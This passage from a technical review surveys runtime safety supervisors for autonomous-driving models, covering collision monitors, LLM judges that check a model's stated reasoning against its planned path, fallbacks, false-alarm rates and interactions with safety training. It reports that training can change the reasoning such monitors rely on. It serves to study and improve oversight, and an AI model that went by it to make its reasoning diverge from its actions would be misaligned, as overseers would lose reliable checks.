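A neural network called BEVFormer first turns the car's camera images into a view from above, with the position, speed and size of each road user. The monitor then projects all movements three seconds ahead, assuming that vehicles keep their current acceleration and steering and that pedestrians walk straight on. It enlarges each vehicle's outline over those three seconds, up to double the size for other vehicles, to allow for prediction errors. The monitor looks for the earliest moment when the car's outline overlaps another. It records a hazard if that moment is no later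 than it was at the previous check, because the plan then shows no sign of avoiding the collision. After four hazards in five checks the supervisor takes over, and it hands the car back after 20 clear checks in a row. Similar checks cover red lights, stop signs and a car that has got stuck.

The fallback plans a path around fixed obstacles and sets the speed with a car-following formula, which slows the car as the gap ahead shrinks. The fallback treats anything the monitor predicts the car will hit as a vehicle ahead. The formula's settings include a braking rate of 20 m/s², more than twice the hard braking in this report's earlier examples, so a real car would need different settings.

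The table shows averages over five runs of the 220 Bench2Drive routes. For the perfect-perception column, the simulator gave the supervisor the true positions of all objects, while the driving model still used its cameras.

| Model | Collisions per km, alone | With Argus | With Argus and perfect perception | Driving score, alone | With Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 8.23 | 4.31 | 4.19 | 39.3 | 60.2 |
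| UniAD | 10.66 | 4.90 | 3.90 | 44.6 | 68.6 |
| VAD | 10.67 | 5.16 | 4.14 | 43.3 | 67.0 |

The supervisor prevented about half the collisions and raised the driving score by about 54%. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 150%, but that average includes a second test on 20 long routes, where scores rose from below 1 to about 2 out of 100 and no car finished a route without a violation.

A takeover counted as necessary if it came within three seconds before a violation. By this standard, the monitor caught 94% of violations, and 36% of its takeovers were unnecessary. Since it prevented only half the collisions, it probably often acted too late or handed the car to a fallback that crashed anyway.

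Each check took about 365 milliseconds, nearly all of it to build the bird's-eye view. That is faster than UniAD, which takes 535 milliseconds to produce a plan. But at 20 m/s a car travels seven metres during one check, and 29 metres if the supervisor has to wait for four checks.

*SafeVL* replaces the geometry with a vision-language model that uses video to predict whether the situation will lead to a collision. It correctly classified 76% of a set of real collision videos and ordinary ones. When used to filter UniAD's plans, it reduced collisions by 8% in another simulated test.

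### Agreement between reasoning and path

*Causal Scene Narration* (2026) points out that checks on distance and speed are not designed to catch a model that has misread which way it should go. Some VLA models write out their reasoning before they plan a path, so the path can also be checked against the reasoning. If a model writes that it will stay in its lane and then plans a turn into the kerb, something has gone wrong, whatever the distances are.

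*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) introduces a monitor for this kind of mismatch and tests it on Alpamayo 1.5, an open Nvidia model that plans 6.4 seconds ahead. The monitor samples the planned path at 0.8-second intervals, along with the car's speed and acceleration. It finds the lane that best fits the path on a detailed map and calculates how far each point is from the centre of that lane. A second AI model, the judge, reads Alpamayo's reasoning and these numbers and scores how well they agree from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

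The lane measurements matter because raw coordinates can be misleading on a curved road. In one scene, Alpamayo's output described moving slightly left to avoid a rubbish bin, but its path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. A judge given only the raw coordinates raised an alarm. But the road curved right, and the path went from about a metre right of the lane's centre to half a metre left of it, as the output had described.

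Yu and colleagues collected 150 plans from simulated scenes and labelled them by hand. In 50, the reasoning was unreliable, usually because it described something that wasn't there, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. They tested the monitor on the other 100. In 26 of these, the path did not match the reasoning. The best judge, Claude Opus 5.5, caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matching plans.

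The monitor does less well as a safety check because a mismatch is not always dangerous. Nine of the 100 plans were unsafe. Yu and colleagues also gathered 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes. They compared their monitor with a simple distance check that raises an alarm if another road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds.

| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | Safe plans flagged (of 91) | Extra unsafe plans flagged (of 15) | Median time per check |
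|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, judged by Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | 7 | Not measured |
| Reasoning, judged by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7 | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Reasoning, judged by Qwen3.5-4B | 7 | 32 | 8 | 30.5 s |
| Reasoning, judged by Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 10 | 0.10 s |
| Two-second distance | 4 | 33 | 4 | Not measured |

In the two unsafe plans that every judge missed, the car's behavior exactly matched its stated intention, so even a perfect check for agreement between the two would have passed them. Only Jev, which outputs probabilities instead of text, came close to the ten checks a second that Alpamayo's planning rate would require, and it raised the most false alarms.

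The larger gap is that the monitor was never tested on the 50 plans with unreliable reasoning, which included eight of the 17 unsafe plans in the whole collection. These plans were excluded because the monitor relies on sound reasoning, but on the road nobody would sort the reasoning by hand. Yu and colleagues also did not connect the alarms to a fallback, so the study measures detection, not crashes prevented.

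### Unfamiliar input

A monitor can also check whether the model's input is unusual, without looking at the plan. SelfOracle, a well-known example, uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress images and rebuild them. The autoencoder rebuilds images poorly when they differ from its training data, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar scene.

Yu and colleagues adapted SelfOracle to their simulator. They trained it on about 126,000 images of normal driving, averaged its error over five frames and set the alarm threshold so that they expected 5% of normal scenes to exceed it. One version flagged 3 of the 9 unsafe plans and 16 of the 91 safe ones. Another flagged 3 safe plans and no unsafe ones. The simulator may have contributed to even these few detections, because its images become distorted when the car leaves the route of the original recording. Yu and colleagues caution that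 SelfOracle may do better in the setting it was made for.

Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, compared several kinds of monitor on the same simulated drives. The driver was Apollo, Baidu's driving system, which has separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. The results may therefore not carry over to a driver that is a single model. One of the monitors was an autoencoder that took the messages between these modules as input instead of images. Their own monitor used the same messages over five frames, but was trained on recorded crashes to predict a collision within three seconds. They set each monitor's threshold on separate drives, aiming to flag 5% of safe frames. The table gives results for a busy intersection, where 99 of 132 test runs ended in a collision. The last two columns count a run as flagged if the monitor raised an alarm on any frame.

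| Monitor | Dangerous frames flagged | Collision runs flagged (of 99) | Safe runs flagged (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 35% | 99 | 33 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 2% | 32 | 8 |
| Autoencoder | 23% | 82 | 32 |
| Learned collision predictor | 65% | 98 | 26 |

The TTC monitor caught every collision, but only because it raised an alarm in every run. Its warnings also came late, a median of 1.1 seconds before impact, compared with 2.8 seconds for the learned predictor and 3.7 for the autoencoder. In a second scenario, in which cars cut in on a motorway, neither TTC nor Responsibility-Sensitive Safety flagged any dangerous frames.

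The learned predictor did best, but unlike the other monitors, it had been trained on crashes by the same driver in the same two scenarios. Each check took only 2.5 milliseconds. With a stricter threshold, meant to flag 1% of safe frames, it flagged 4 of the safe runs at the intersection but only 64 of the 99 collisions.

Unfamiliarity is a weak sign of danger in both studies. A street with unusual decorations may be safe, and a model can misjudge a kind of left turn it has seen thousands of times. A monitor that detects unfamiliarity may still be useful as a warning that other checks are less reliable than usual.

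### Rules over a map of the scene

Traffic rules refer to lanes, lights and pedestrians, but a car's sensors produce pixels and distances. *Scene Flow Specifications* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) connects the two with a scene graph, which lists each object in the scene and its relation to the others, such as "in the same lane" or "controls this lane". Engineers write rules about the graph and how it changes over time. In an example from *STADA* (2026), a car whose lane is controlled by a stop sign must stop, wait and go only when the way is clear. An earlier framework, *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs*, checked three of the top driving systems on CARLA's public leaderboard for violations of such rules.

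*GuardAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) went further and used the rules to change what the car does. A perception system finds the road users in the camera image and answers a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cyclist in front is getting closer. Rules turn the answers into constraints, in this case that the car must slow down or stop. A statistical model combines the constraints from the last four steps to anticipate dangers that are still developing. The supervisor has no numerical alarm threshold and steps in whenever the driving model's chosen action breaks an active constraint. As a fallback, it adds a sentence about the constraint to the prompt and runs the same model again.

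Zhang and colleagues tested this on accident cases from the VRU-Accident benchmark, where GPT-4o judged whether each model's decision would lead to an accident.

| Model | Accident rate alone | With GuardAD | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | 64.1% | 35.6% | 44% |
| Dolphins | 89.3% | 32.5% | 64% |
| EM-VLM4AD | 53.9% | 43.1% | 20% |

These results come from graded decisions, not crashes, and the grading is uncertain. When a second language model did the grading, DriveLM's accident rate without the supervisor was 81%. In closed-loop driving in CARLA, GuardAD raised the share of routes that DriveLM completed successfully from 8.5% to 12.3%. DriveLM's average response time rose from 1.36 to 1.77 seconds with GuardAD. Zhang and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate, but GuardAD slightly improved the models' answers to ordinary driving questions, so false alarms can't have done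 much harm there.

The analysis of DriveLM's failures shows that the supervisor helped most with the kinds of failure its rules covered. Violations of traffic rules fell by 74%, and failures caused by the sudden movements of other road users fell by 66%. Bad decisions that involved neither fell by only 19%. As in the earlier example, the supervisor can detect only the events that its rules describe.

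### False alarms and base rates

All these test sets contain far more danger than ordinary driving. Suppose a competent model proposes one dangerous plan in 100,000, and its monitor catches every dangerous plan but also flags one safe plan in 1,000. In 100,000 plans, the monitor will raise one true alarm and about 100 false ones. A model that plans ten times a second produces 100,000 plans in less than three hours, so there will be a false alarm about every 100 seconds. For half the alarms to be true, the monitor could flag only about one safe plan in 100,000.

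None of the monitors above comes close. The best version of Yu and colleagues' monitor flagged 18 of 91 safe plans, or about one in five. The researchers chose their scenes for variety, so the rate should be lower in routine traffic, but it would have to fall about 200-fold just to reach the example's rate of one in 1,000.

False alarms matter more as a model improves. The Argus monitor's results imply about 94 justified takeovers and 53 needless ones for every 100 violations. If training made violations ten times rarer and the number of needless takeovers stayed the same, there would be about 9 justified takeovers for every 53 needless ones. The share of takeovers that were justified would fall from 64% to 15%, even though the monitor would be just as good at telling safe plans from dangerous ones.

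Yu and colleagues tested a rule that raises an alarm only if two plans in a row fail the check, using Qwen3.5-4B as the judge and 92 of the plans. The rule reduced false alarms about mismatches from 16 to 2, but it also reduced correct alarms from 22 to 15.

How many false alarms a developer can accept depends on what the car does in response. Yu and colleagues suggest a strict threshold if an alarm triggers a fallback manoeuvre, and a loose one if it only saves the plan for engineers to review. Needless takeovers can make the driving worse. In a test on only ten routes, Wang and colleagues enlarged the predicted outlines further, so that the supervisor detected hazards in more places. The share of justified takeovers fell from 67% to 43%, and UniAD's driving score fell from 84 to 64.

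### When the fallback is unsafe

A correct alarm helps only if the fallback drives better than the model would have. Wang and colleagues tested this on the same ten routes by keeping the monitor and simplifying the fallback to plain car-following, which reacts only to the nearest vehicle ahead. The full fallback also slows for anything on a collision course and steers around obstacles. With the full fallback instead of plain car-following, collisions per kilometre fell from 12.3 to zero for UniAD, from 8.2 to zero for VAD, and from 5.6 to 1.0 for TCP.

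Both supervisors used the same monitor, and the fallback accounted for nearly all the difference between the one that worked and the one that didn't. Studies that test only a monitor don't measure the fallback's effect.

Braking to a stop is the most common last resort. When Zhang and colleagues made GuardAD force a cautious action, such as a stop, after each violation instead of asking the model again, DriveLM's accident rate fell further, to 28.7%. But the score for the quality of its driving decisions dropped from 42.4 with no supervisor to 38.2, whereas asking again raised it to 52.2. The accident rate may also understate the risk of forced stops, because no following traffic had to react to them.

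Some designs do not check the last resort. *Mosaic* (2026) verifies one plan from a learned planner and one from a rule-based planner, and if both fail, it makes an emergency stop without verifying it. When *AutoAgent0* (2026) can't find a plan that passes its safety check, it brakes, even though the braking has not passed the check either. It is hard to see what else a car could do at that point, but it means that the car relies on a manoeuvre no check has approved in what are likely to be the most dangerous situations.

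*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes four responses for a robot to try in order: a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance, backing up to an earlier safe position, searching for a new plan, and asking a human operator for help. The second is rarely an option on a motorway. The paper also recommends reporting how often a system uses its fallback alongside its collision rate, since a robot that stops constantly is safe but useless. Wang and colleagues report the share of takeovers that were unnecessary, but not the number of takeovers per kilometre.

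### Shared cameras and detectors

*Physical AI* (2026) warns that a policy that checks its own plan gives limited protection if the check relies on the same faulty representation of the world as the plan, and recommends separate monitors and sensors. GuardAD partly shares this weakness because errors in identifying road users carry over into its rules. Yu and colleagues' monitor assumes the reasoning is correct and uses no observations of the road, so its check leaves out any pedestrian the reasoning omits.

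The Argus experiment gives a rough measure of how much perception matters. Its supervisor, which used the same cameras as the driving model, reduced collisions by 51% on average. When given the true positions of all objects, it reduced them by 57%. Most of the remaining collisions therefore had causes other than perception, such as wrong predictions of how other road users would move, late takeovers or the fallback's own driving.

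Perception mattered more for some tasks than for others. The supervisor prevented all failures to obey stop signs and red lights when it had true positions, but only about half when it relied on cameras. In overtaking scenarios, VAD's success rate stayed at 20% with the camera-based supervisor but reached 44% with true positions. The gap may be wider on real roads, where glare and dirty lenses can make the model and its supervisor fail at once. CARLA's routes include rain and darkness, but simulated images probably leave out much of what makes real cameras fail.

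### What a fixed model can show

These experiments show that a supervisor can prevent many crashes by a weak model. UniAD crashed more than ten times per kilometre without a supervisor, and a model that crashes so often has many failures that are easy to catch. Terrosi and colleagues found that the share of failures a supervisor prevents can change as the model trains, so these results may not carry over to a safety-trained model.

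Argus prevented between 48% and 54% of collisions for each of the three models it was tested on, but these models had learned from the same recordings and may fail in similar ways. GuardAD's benefit varied much more, from 20% to 64%, and was smallest for EM-VLM4AD, the model with the lowest accident rate without GuardAD. This may be because the failures that remain in better models are harder to prevent. GuardAD also depends on the model to correct itself, so EM-VLM4AD may have benefited less because it is worse at following the hint in its prompt.

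Training can also change the reasoning that some monitors use as evidence. Nvidia trained an earlier Alpamayo model with a reward for agreement between its reasoning and its path, which is what Yu and colleagues' monitor checks. Yu and colleagues also cite a human evaluation of Alpamayo models in which RL training often improved the paths while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. After such training, a monitor that compares the two could raise more false alarms even though the model drives better.

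A supervisor can be retrained as well. Cheng and colleagues searched for drives on which their collision predictor made mistakes and added them to its training data. The retrained predictor flagged 48% of the dangerous frames it had missed before at the intersection. After safety training changes how a driving model fails, a developer could use the same method to find the failures that the old supervisor misses. Cheng and colleagues did not test this, because they kept the driver fixed throughout.

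## Experiments that combine safety training with a runtime layer

Calculating the interaction between safety training and a supervisor requires results from the same model with both, with neither, and with each alone. *Causal Scene Narration* reports all four results for a VLA model driving in CARLA. It found no clear interaction, but it could hardly have found one, because the training did not improve the model's driving and the supervisor's checks never detected anything in the logged runs. Tests of planners on nuPlan add some indirect evidence. A rule-based layer helped a planner trained by imitation more than one with RL fine-tuning, but only in some kinds of simulated traffic.

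### The LMDrive experiment

The driving model was LMDrive, which takes camera images, lidar readings and text. The text includes an instruction, such as "turn left", and sometimes a warning, for example about pedestrians. A seven-billion-parameter language model uses this input to predict waypoints for a conventional controller. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether better-written text would improve the driving. They added safety training and a runtime supervisor to see whether better text still helped when combined with them.

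The test used 16 difficult routes in eight towns. Four were at night, five in rain, three in dense fog and only four in clear daylight. Each version of the car drove every route five times.

For the safety training, the researchers collected 51,124 rankings of actions, all from one town, Town01. Each ranking contains an expert's action followed by two or three worse ones in order of increasing risk. Turns make up 40% of the rankings and ordinary driving makes up 28%, but scenes with pedestrians and scenes with red lights make up only about 3% each.

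### A loss for ranked actions

Ordinary DPO learns from pairs, but these rankings contain three or four actions. The researchers therefore used the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best action from the whole list, then the best of those left, and so on. Number the actions from 1 (the expert's) to the riskiest, and let

r_i = log( p_i / q_i )

where p_i and q_i are, as in DPO, the probabilities of action i under the model in training and the reference copy. The loss for one ranking is

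loss = −Σ_i log [ exp(β·r_i) / Σ_{j≥i} exp(β·r_j) ] − λ·log p_1

Each fraction is the probability of choosing action i from the actions not yet chosen. With two actions, the first part of the loss is the DPO loss. With four, it starts at log 24, because there are 24 possible orders and all are equally likely at first. It falls as the correct order becomes more likely.

The constant β was 0.35 for turns, pedestrians and red lights, and 0.12 for ordinary driving. Early in training, the strength of an update is proportional to β, so a turn counts about three times as much as a stretch of ordinary driving.

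The last term is a negative log-likelihood (NLL), and the method is called PL-DPO-NLL. The term addresses the weakness of DPO mentioned earlier, that the loss can fall while the preferred action becomes less likely. Suppose the reference copy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.4 and a riskier action 0.2, and training lowers these to 0.3 and 0.05. With β at 0.35, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52, although the model is now less likely to do what the expert did. The researchers set λ to 0.1, so the extra term rises by about 0.03 in this example, which discourages the change but doesn't rule it out. The term matters more later in training, because the ranking part has less effect on the probabilities once the order is right, while the extra term's effect stays just as strong.

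### Two monitors

One of the two supervisors is a Simplex arrangement with two checks. The first checks direction before a turn. Until the car enters the junction, the last predicted waypoint must lie more than 20 degrees to the correct side. This check is off inside the junction, because the waypoints there look straight relative to the turning car and would cause false alarms. The second check detects a stuck car, defined as one that applies the throttle for 1.5 seconds without exceeding 0.1 m/s. Neither check measures the distance to other road users. If either fails, CARLA's rule-based driver takes over at reduced speed for at least one second. This fallback has access to the map and the true positions of all road users.

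The other supervisor is simpler and brakes hard whenever time-to-collision (TTC) falls below two seconds.

The table shows the results with 95% uncertainty ranges.

| Safety training | Supervisor | Driving score | Route completion | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.54 ± 3.00 | 48.3% | 0.729 ± 0.034 |
| No | Direction and stuck | 34.10 ± 2.25 | 45.5% | 0.785 ± 0.038 |
| Yes | None | 32.49 ± 3.34 | 44.9% | 0.754 ± 0.021 |
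| Yes | Direction and stuck | 33.17 ± 1.42 | 44.5% | 0.787 ± 0.022 |
| Yes | TTC braking | 22.02 ± 4.07 | 33.7% | 0.658 ± 0.037 |

### The interaction in the LMDrive results

The direction-and-stuck supervisor raised the driving score by 1.56 points for the untrained model and by 0.68 for the trained one, an interaction of −0.88 points. It raised the infraction score by 0.056 and 0.033, respectively, an interaction of −0.023. Taken at face value, both interactions mean that the supervisor helped a little less after safety training.

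Neither number is distinguishable from zero. If the runs are independent, the uncertainties in the four driving scores combine to about ±5.2 points, so the true interaction could be from about −6 to +4. For the infraction score, the combined uncertainty is about ±0.06. Reducing the driving score's uncertainty to ±0.88 would have taken about 175 repetitions of each version instead of five.

Even these ranges are too narrow for other roads, because they only reflect repeated runs on the same 16 routes. The researchers checked how much one result depends on the choice of routes. Adding words such as "but" and "before" to the scene text raised the untrained model's driving score by 3.96 points, but the range across routes was −3.86 to 13.41, and a few routes produced most of the gain. The interaction between training and the supervisor may depend on the routes just as much.

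Another problem, which more data would not solve, is that the training had no measurable benefit. It changed the unsupervised car's driving score by 0.05 points. The experiment therefore can't show whether effective training would duplicate some of a supervisor's work and make the supervisor less useful.

### Why the training did not help

The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to distribution shift. All the rankings came from Town01, and the researchers suggest that worse driving in the other seven towns cancelled out any improvement there. They do not break the scores down by town, so this remains a guess.

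Consistent with this explanation, *Safety-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models via Plackett-Luce Preference Learning with NLL Regularization* (Li, Thompson and colleagues) reports that the same training method raised a VLA model's driving score in CARLA by 8.4%, to 58.26. According to *Causal Scene Narration*, scores between 50 and 60 are typical of tests in one town in clear weather, so that test was probably easier and may have been closer to the training data. If so, an experiment under those conditions would at least have had a training effect whose interaction with the runtime layer it could measure.

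### A monitor that never fired

The researchers logged activations of the two checks in 96 drives with the trained model, half of them with the new scene text, and found none. The fallback never took over, so the supervisor's small gains with this model cannot have come from catching errors. The researchers did not log activations for the untrained model, so some of its 1.56-point gain could in principle have come from takeovers.

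The trained model covered less than half of its routes on average, and its infraction score shows that it committed offences on the way. The supervisor's checks covered none of the errors that mattered on these routes, so in Popov and Strigini's terms it was a partial checker whose specification left those errors out.

The supervisor still affected the driving, because its software also limited the controls at every step, whether or not a check had failed. It capped steering at 0.8 in either direction and throttle at 0.9, on scales where 1 is the maximum. The gains in the table are therefore due to these limits or to chance. The experiment combined safety training with permanent limits on the controls, rather than with a supervisor that detects danger and responds to it.

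### Braking on time-to-collision

TTC braking reduced the trained model's driving score by about a third, from 32.49 to 22.02. According to the researchers, false alarms made the car stop and start repeatedly until the simulator ended the drive because the car was blocking the road. This explains the shorter distance covered, but not why the infraction score also got worse.

Emergency braking did much better in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment in the same simulator, but their supervisor could brake only just before a recorded crash, so it could not brake needlessly. The supervisor in the LMDrive experiment could brake at any time, so that experiment's results include the full effect of false alarms.

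The researchers did not test TTC braking on the untrained model, so its interaction with the training is unknown. If the trained model kept longer gaps, it would trigger fewer false alarms, and TTC braking would harm it less than it harmed the untrained model. That would be a positive interaction, even though TTC braking would make both models drive worse.

### Richer scene text as a runtime layer

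The new scene text is also a kind of runtime layer, since it works while the car drives and leaves the weights unchanged. However, it changes the model's input instead of checking its output. A program takes the true positions of nearby road users from the simulator and writes an instruction for the model, such as to turn left but first yield to a pedestrian crossing five metres away. This layer clearly worked, and the researchers tested it with and without safety training.

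| Text | Gain without safety training | Gain with safety training | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 6.2 | 6.9 | +0.7 |
| Facts linked by words such as "but" and "before" | 10.1 | 8.0 | −2.2 |

The combined uncertainty is about ±5.4 points for the first interaction and ±6.5 for the second. The researchers suggest that preference training may have taught the model some of the connections that the linking words supply, which would make the words less useful, but they say their data do not establish this.

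Adding the direction-and-stuck supervisor to the trained model with the linked text lowered the driving score from 40.45 to 35.74. The checks did not fire in these runs either, so the researchers attribute the drop to the supervisor's limits on the controls. They argue that the text gives the model early information about hazards, so it steers more sharply to avoid them and the steering limit cuts the manoeuvre short. Without the text, they say, the model steers gently and rarely reaches the limits.

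The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by removing the limits. They also cite the narrow uncertainty range of the lower score as evidence that the loss was systematic. The higher score's range is much wider, though, and the two overlap slightly, so the loss is probably real but its size is uncertain.

If the explanation is right, a supervisor can become harmful when the model improves. Limits that don't worsen a timid model's driving may hold back a model that has learned to take evasive action. Safety training could change the model in the same way the text did.

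### Other experiments with all four results

Three of the experiments described earlier also have results for all four combinations, although the papers do not calculate the interaction. In the CARLA experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, the untrained and trained models are the first and last stages of the network's training. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned policies for simulated cars, with the filter active and a penalty for corrections. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained drones with and without a small penalty for violations.

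| Experiment | Measure | Supervisor's effect without training | Supervisor's effect with training | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | Driving score | +1.56 | +0.68 | −0.88 |
| Terrosi and colleagues | Crashes per km | −0.70 | −0.25 | +0.46 |
| Xu and colleagues | Collisions per km | −0.89 | −0.04 | +0.85 |
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | Return | −21.9 | −11.9 | +10.0 |

For crashes and collisions, a positive interaction means the supervisor prevented fewer after training, mainly because there were fewer left to prevent. When the effect is measured as the percentage prevented, the interaction disappears in Xu and colleagues' experiment but remains in Terrosi and colleagues', where that percentage also fell after training.

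The drone experiments show an interaction in the other direction, because training reduced the performance lost by adding the filter. Training can therefore reduce both the number of crashes a supervisor prevents and how much it interferes with useful driving.

None of the three experiments isolates the effect of safety training on a driving model. One used general driving practice, another trained the policy together with its filter, and the third used drones. The LMDrive experiment's design comes closer, but its results are the least informative of the four.

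### Rule-based post-processing on nuPlan

On nuPlan, developers often test a learned planner with and without rule-based post-processing, but those who develop training methods tend to avoid combining the two. For example, Gong and colleagues excluded planners that rely heavily on such rules from their comparison because they wanted to measure what the planners had learned.

Many of these rules come from PDM-Closed, a planner with no learned parts. As *Mosaic* describes it, PDM-Closed picks the lanes to follow and creates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions across the lane. It simulates the car driving each one, assuming other road users keep their current velocity. It then scores the results for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If the car is moving slowly and would cause a collision within two seconds, the planner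 brakes instead.

Developers can apply the same steps to a learned planner's output. PLUTO, a planner trained by imitation, proposes several paths, and PDM-Closed's scoring can help choose among them. A refinement module typically creates variations on the learned planner's path, then simulates and scores them before the car drives the best one. Tang and colleagues added an existing module of this type to Plan-R1, their planner with RL fine-tuning, as the developers of Diffusion Planner had done with a planner trained only by imitation. Neither team adjusted the module's settings, so comparing the two planners is reasonably fair.

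The table shows scores on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. The last column gives the module's gain as a share of the points the planner was missing without it.

| Traffic | Planner | Without module | With module | Gain | Share of missing points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 82.80 | 92.90 | 10.10 | 59% |
| Reactive | Plan-R1 (imitation and RL) | 87.69 | 93.54 | 5.85 | 48% |
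| Non-reactive | Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.87 | 94.26 | 4.39 | 43% |
| Non-reactive | Plan-R1 (imitation and RL) | 88.98 | 94.72 | 5.74 | 52% |

The module added 4.25 points less to the RL-trained planner, Plan-R1, than to Diffusion Planner in reactive traffic, but 1.35 points more in non-reactive traffic. This difference comes almost entirely from Diffusion Planner, which scores seven points lower in reactive traffic. Jaeger and colleagues explain that imitation planners have trouble adapting to reactive traffic because they learn from traffic that does not react to them. Plan-R1 trained with simulated road users that responded to its actions, and its score drops by only about one point. The module seems to correct a weakness that this training had already removed from Plan-R1.

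Figures for other imitation-trained planners support this reading but also show how uncertain it is. In reactive traffic, post-processing added 9.1 points to FlowPlanner, according to *RAD-LAD* (2026), and figures in *Mosaic* imply a gain of 7.6 for FlowDrive. Both gains are larger than Plan-R1's. For PLUTO, however, the gain is 7.0 points in *RAD-LAD* and 11.7 in Tang and colleagues' figures. This 4.7-point difference for the same planner is larger than the 4.25 points that separate Diffusion Planner from Plan-R1.

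### One missing result

Diffusion Planner and Plan-R1 differ in much more than RL fine-tuning, so the difference between their gains is not a true interaction. For that, the module would have to run on Plan-R1 both before and after its RL training. Tang and colleagues report three of the four results on Test14-random, a smaller set of scenarios. These are the scores in reactive traffic:

| Plan-R1 | Without module | With module |
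|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 82.81 | Not reported |
| Imitation and RL | 90.04 | 93.71 |

We can estimate the missing result from Diffusion Planner because, without the module, it scores almost the same as Plan-R1 before RL (82.93 against 82.81). The module raises Diffusion Planner's score by 8.8 points, to 91.75. If it would raise Plan-R1's pre-RL score by the same amount, the interaction between RL and the module is about −5 points. RL training would then add about 2 points with the module, compared with 7.2 without it.

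That would mean the two layers have diminishing returns, but neither would fully replace the other, since the planner with both would still score highest. The estimate is rough because two planners with the same average can fail in different scenarios, and two points on this set correspond to only about five of the 261 scenarios. Tang and colleagues have published their code and trained models, so another team should be able to produce the missing result without much work.

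The pattern also reverses on interPlan, the set of altered nuPlan scenes in which training had carried over poorly. Post-processing raised the RL-trained Plan-R1's score by 15.7 points, from 56.64 to 72.33, but raised PLUTO's by only 6.1, from 57.74 to 63.88. The two planners used different post-processing, which may explain the difference. PDM-Closed scored 69.64 on interPlan without any learned planner, so the rules may account for most of Plan-R1's result.

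### Scores and collisions

Plan-R1's reward closely follows the nuPlan score. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) points out that PDM-Closed's scoring does too. Combining training and post-processing that both target the evaluation score should bring diminishing returns, since each picks up points that the other would otherwise have gained. A runtime layer designed for dangers that the score doesn't measure might add as much after training as before, but nuPlan would not show its benefit.

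Copying nuPlan's scoring criteria only partly explains why rule-based planners do well on it. Look tested 16 hand-written planners that chose paths by their own criteria. The best scored 90.4 on Val14 in reactive traffic, close to PDM-Closed's 92.1.

GIGAFLOW, trained entirely by RL in simulated traffic, scores 93.8 on Val14 in reactive traffic without rules, slightly above Plan-R1 with the refinement module. This is the best evidence on nuPlan that training can replace post-processing. Post-processing might still improve GIGAFLOW, however, and planners with equal scores may not be equally safe.

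*Mosaic* shows how far scores and safety can diverge. The system takes one path from PDM-Closed and one from FlowDrive with post-processing. A verifier rejects any path it predicts will cause a collision within two seconds, and a separate scorer chooses from the remaining paths. The table gives results for Val14 in reactive traffic.

| Version | Score | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both planners, no verifier | 92.82 | 40 |
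| FlowDrive with verifier | 93.37 | 15 |
| Both planners with verifier | 94.18 | 16 |

Removing the verifier increased collisions two and a half times but lowered the total score by only 1.4 points. Adding a second planner raised the score by 0.8 points without preventing any collisions. The total score therefore does not show whether the refinement module's gains came mainly from fewer collisions or from smoother and faster driving.

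The module also differs from a supervisor in that it intervenes in every plan, not only dangerous ones, and builds on the path that the planner proposes. Both the module and the planner receive the exact positions of other road users, so the test does not include the perception errors that might make both fail on a real road.

*Mosaic* also recorded how often its two planners failed together. The verifier rejected PDM-Closed's path in 0.45% of time steps and FlowDrive's in 0.37%. If the rejections were independent, it would have rejected both in about three of the 166,806 steps. It rejected both in 197, about 70 times as many. Some situations are hard for any planner, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and errors in the verifier's predictions can affect both paths. A backup planner therefore helps less often than the two rejection rates suggest, though in most steps where the verifier rejected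 one planner's path, it accepted the other's.

### More realistic traffic

The reactive test on nuPlan is less realistic than its name suggests. Each simulated vehicle follows the centre of its lane and adjusts its speed with a standard car-following formula, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Pedestrians and cyclists do not react, because nuPlan's developers found their behaviour too hard to model (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024). Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues object in *When Planners Meet Reality* (2025) that IDM vehicles cannot respond to a car in the next lane, and that such passive traffic can hide a planner's weaknesses. PDM-Closed may have a particular advantage in this test because it uses IDM to create its candidate paths.

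Researchers have started to replace these vehicles with ones controlled by learned models. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests its planner in traffic controlled by a model trained on human driving, as well as in the two standard kinds of traffic. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned model to control the vehicles that interact most with the tested car, while the others repeat their recorded movements. The simulated vehicles could edge around the car or yield to it at a junction. In a realism check, 1.45% of them collided with the car, close to the 1.53% in replayed recordings. The rate for IDM vehicles was 2.33%.

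| Planner | Test14-random, IDM traffic | Test14-random, learned traffic | Test14-hard, IDM traffic | Test14-hard, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules with learned adjustments) | 91.29 | 90.48 | 76.07 | 67.44 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 83.21 | 88.46 | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 78.86 | 84.98 | 60.34 | 73.41 |

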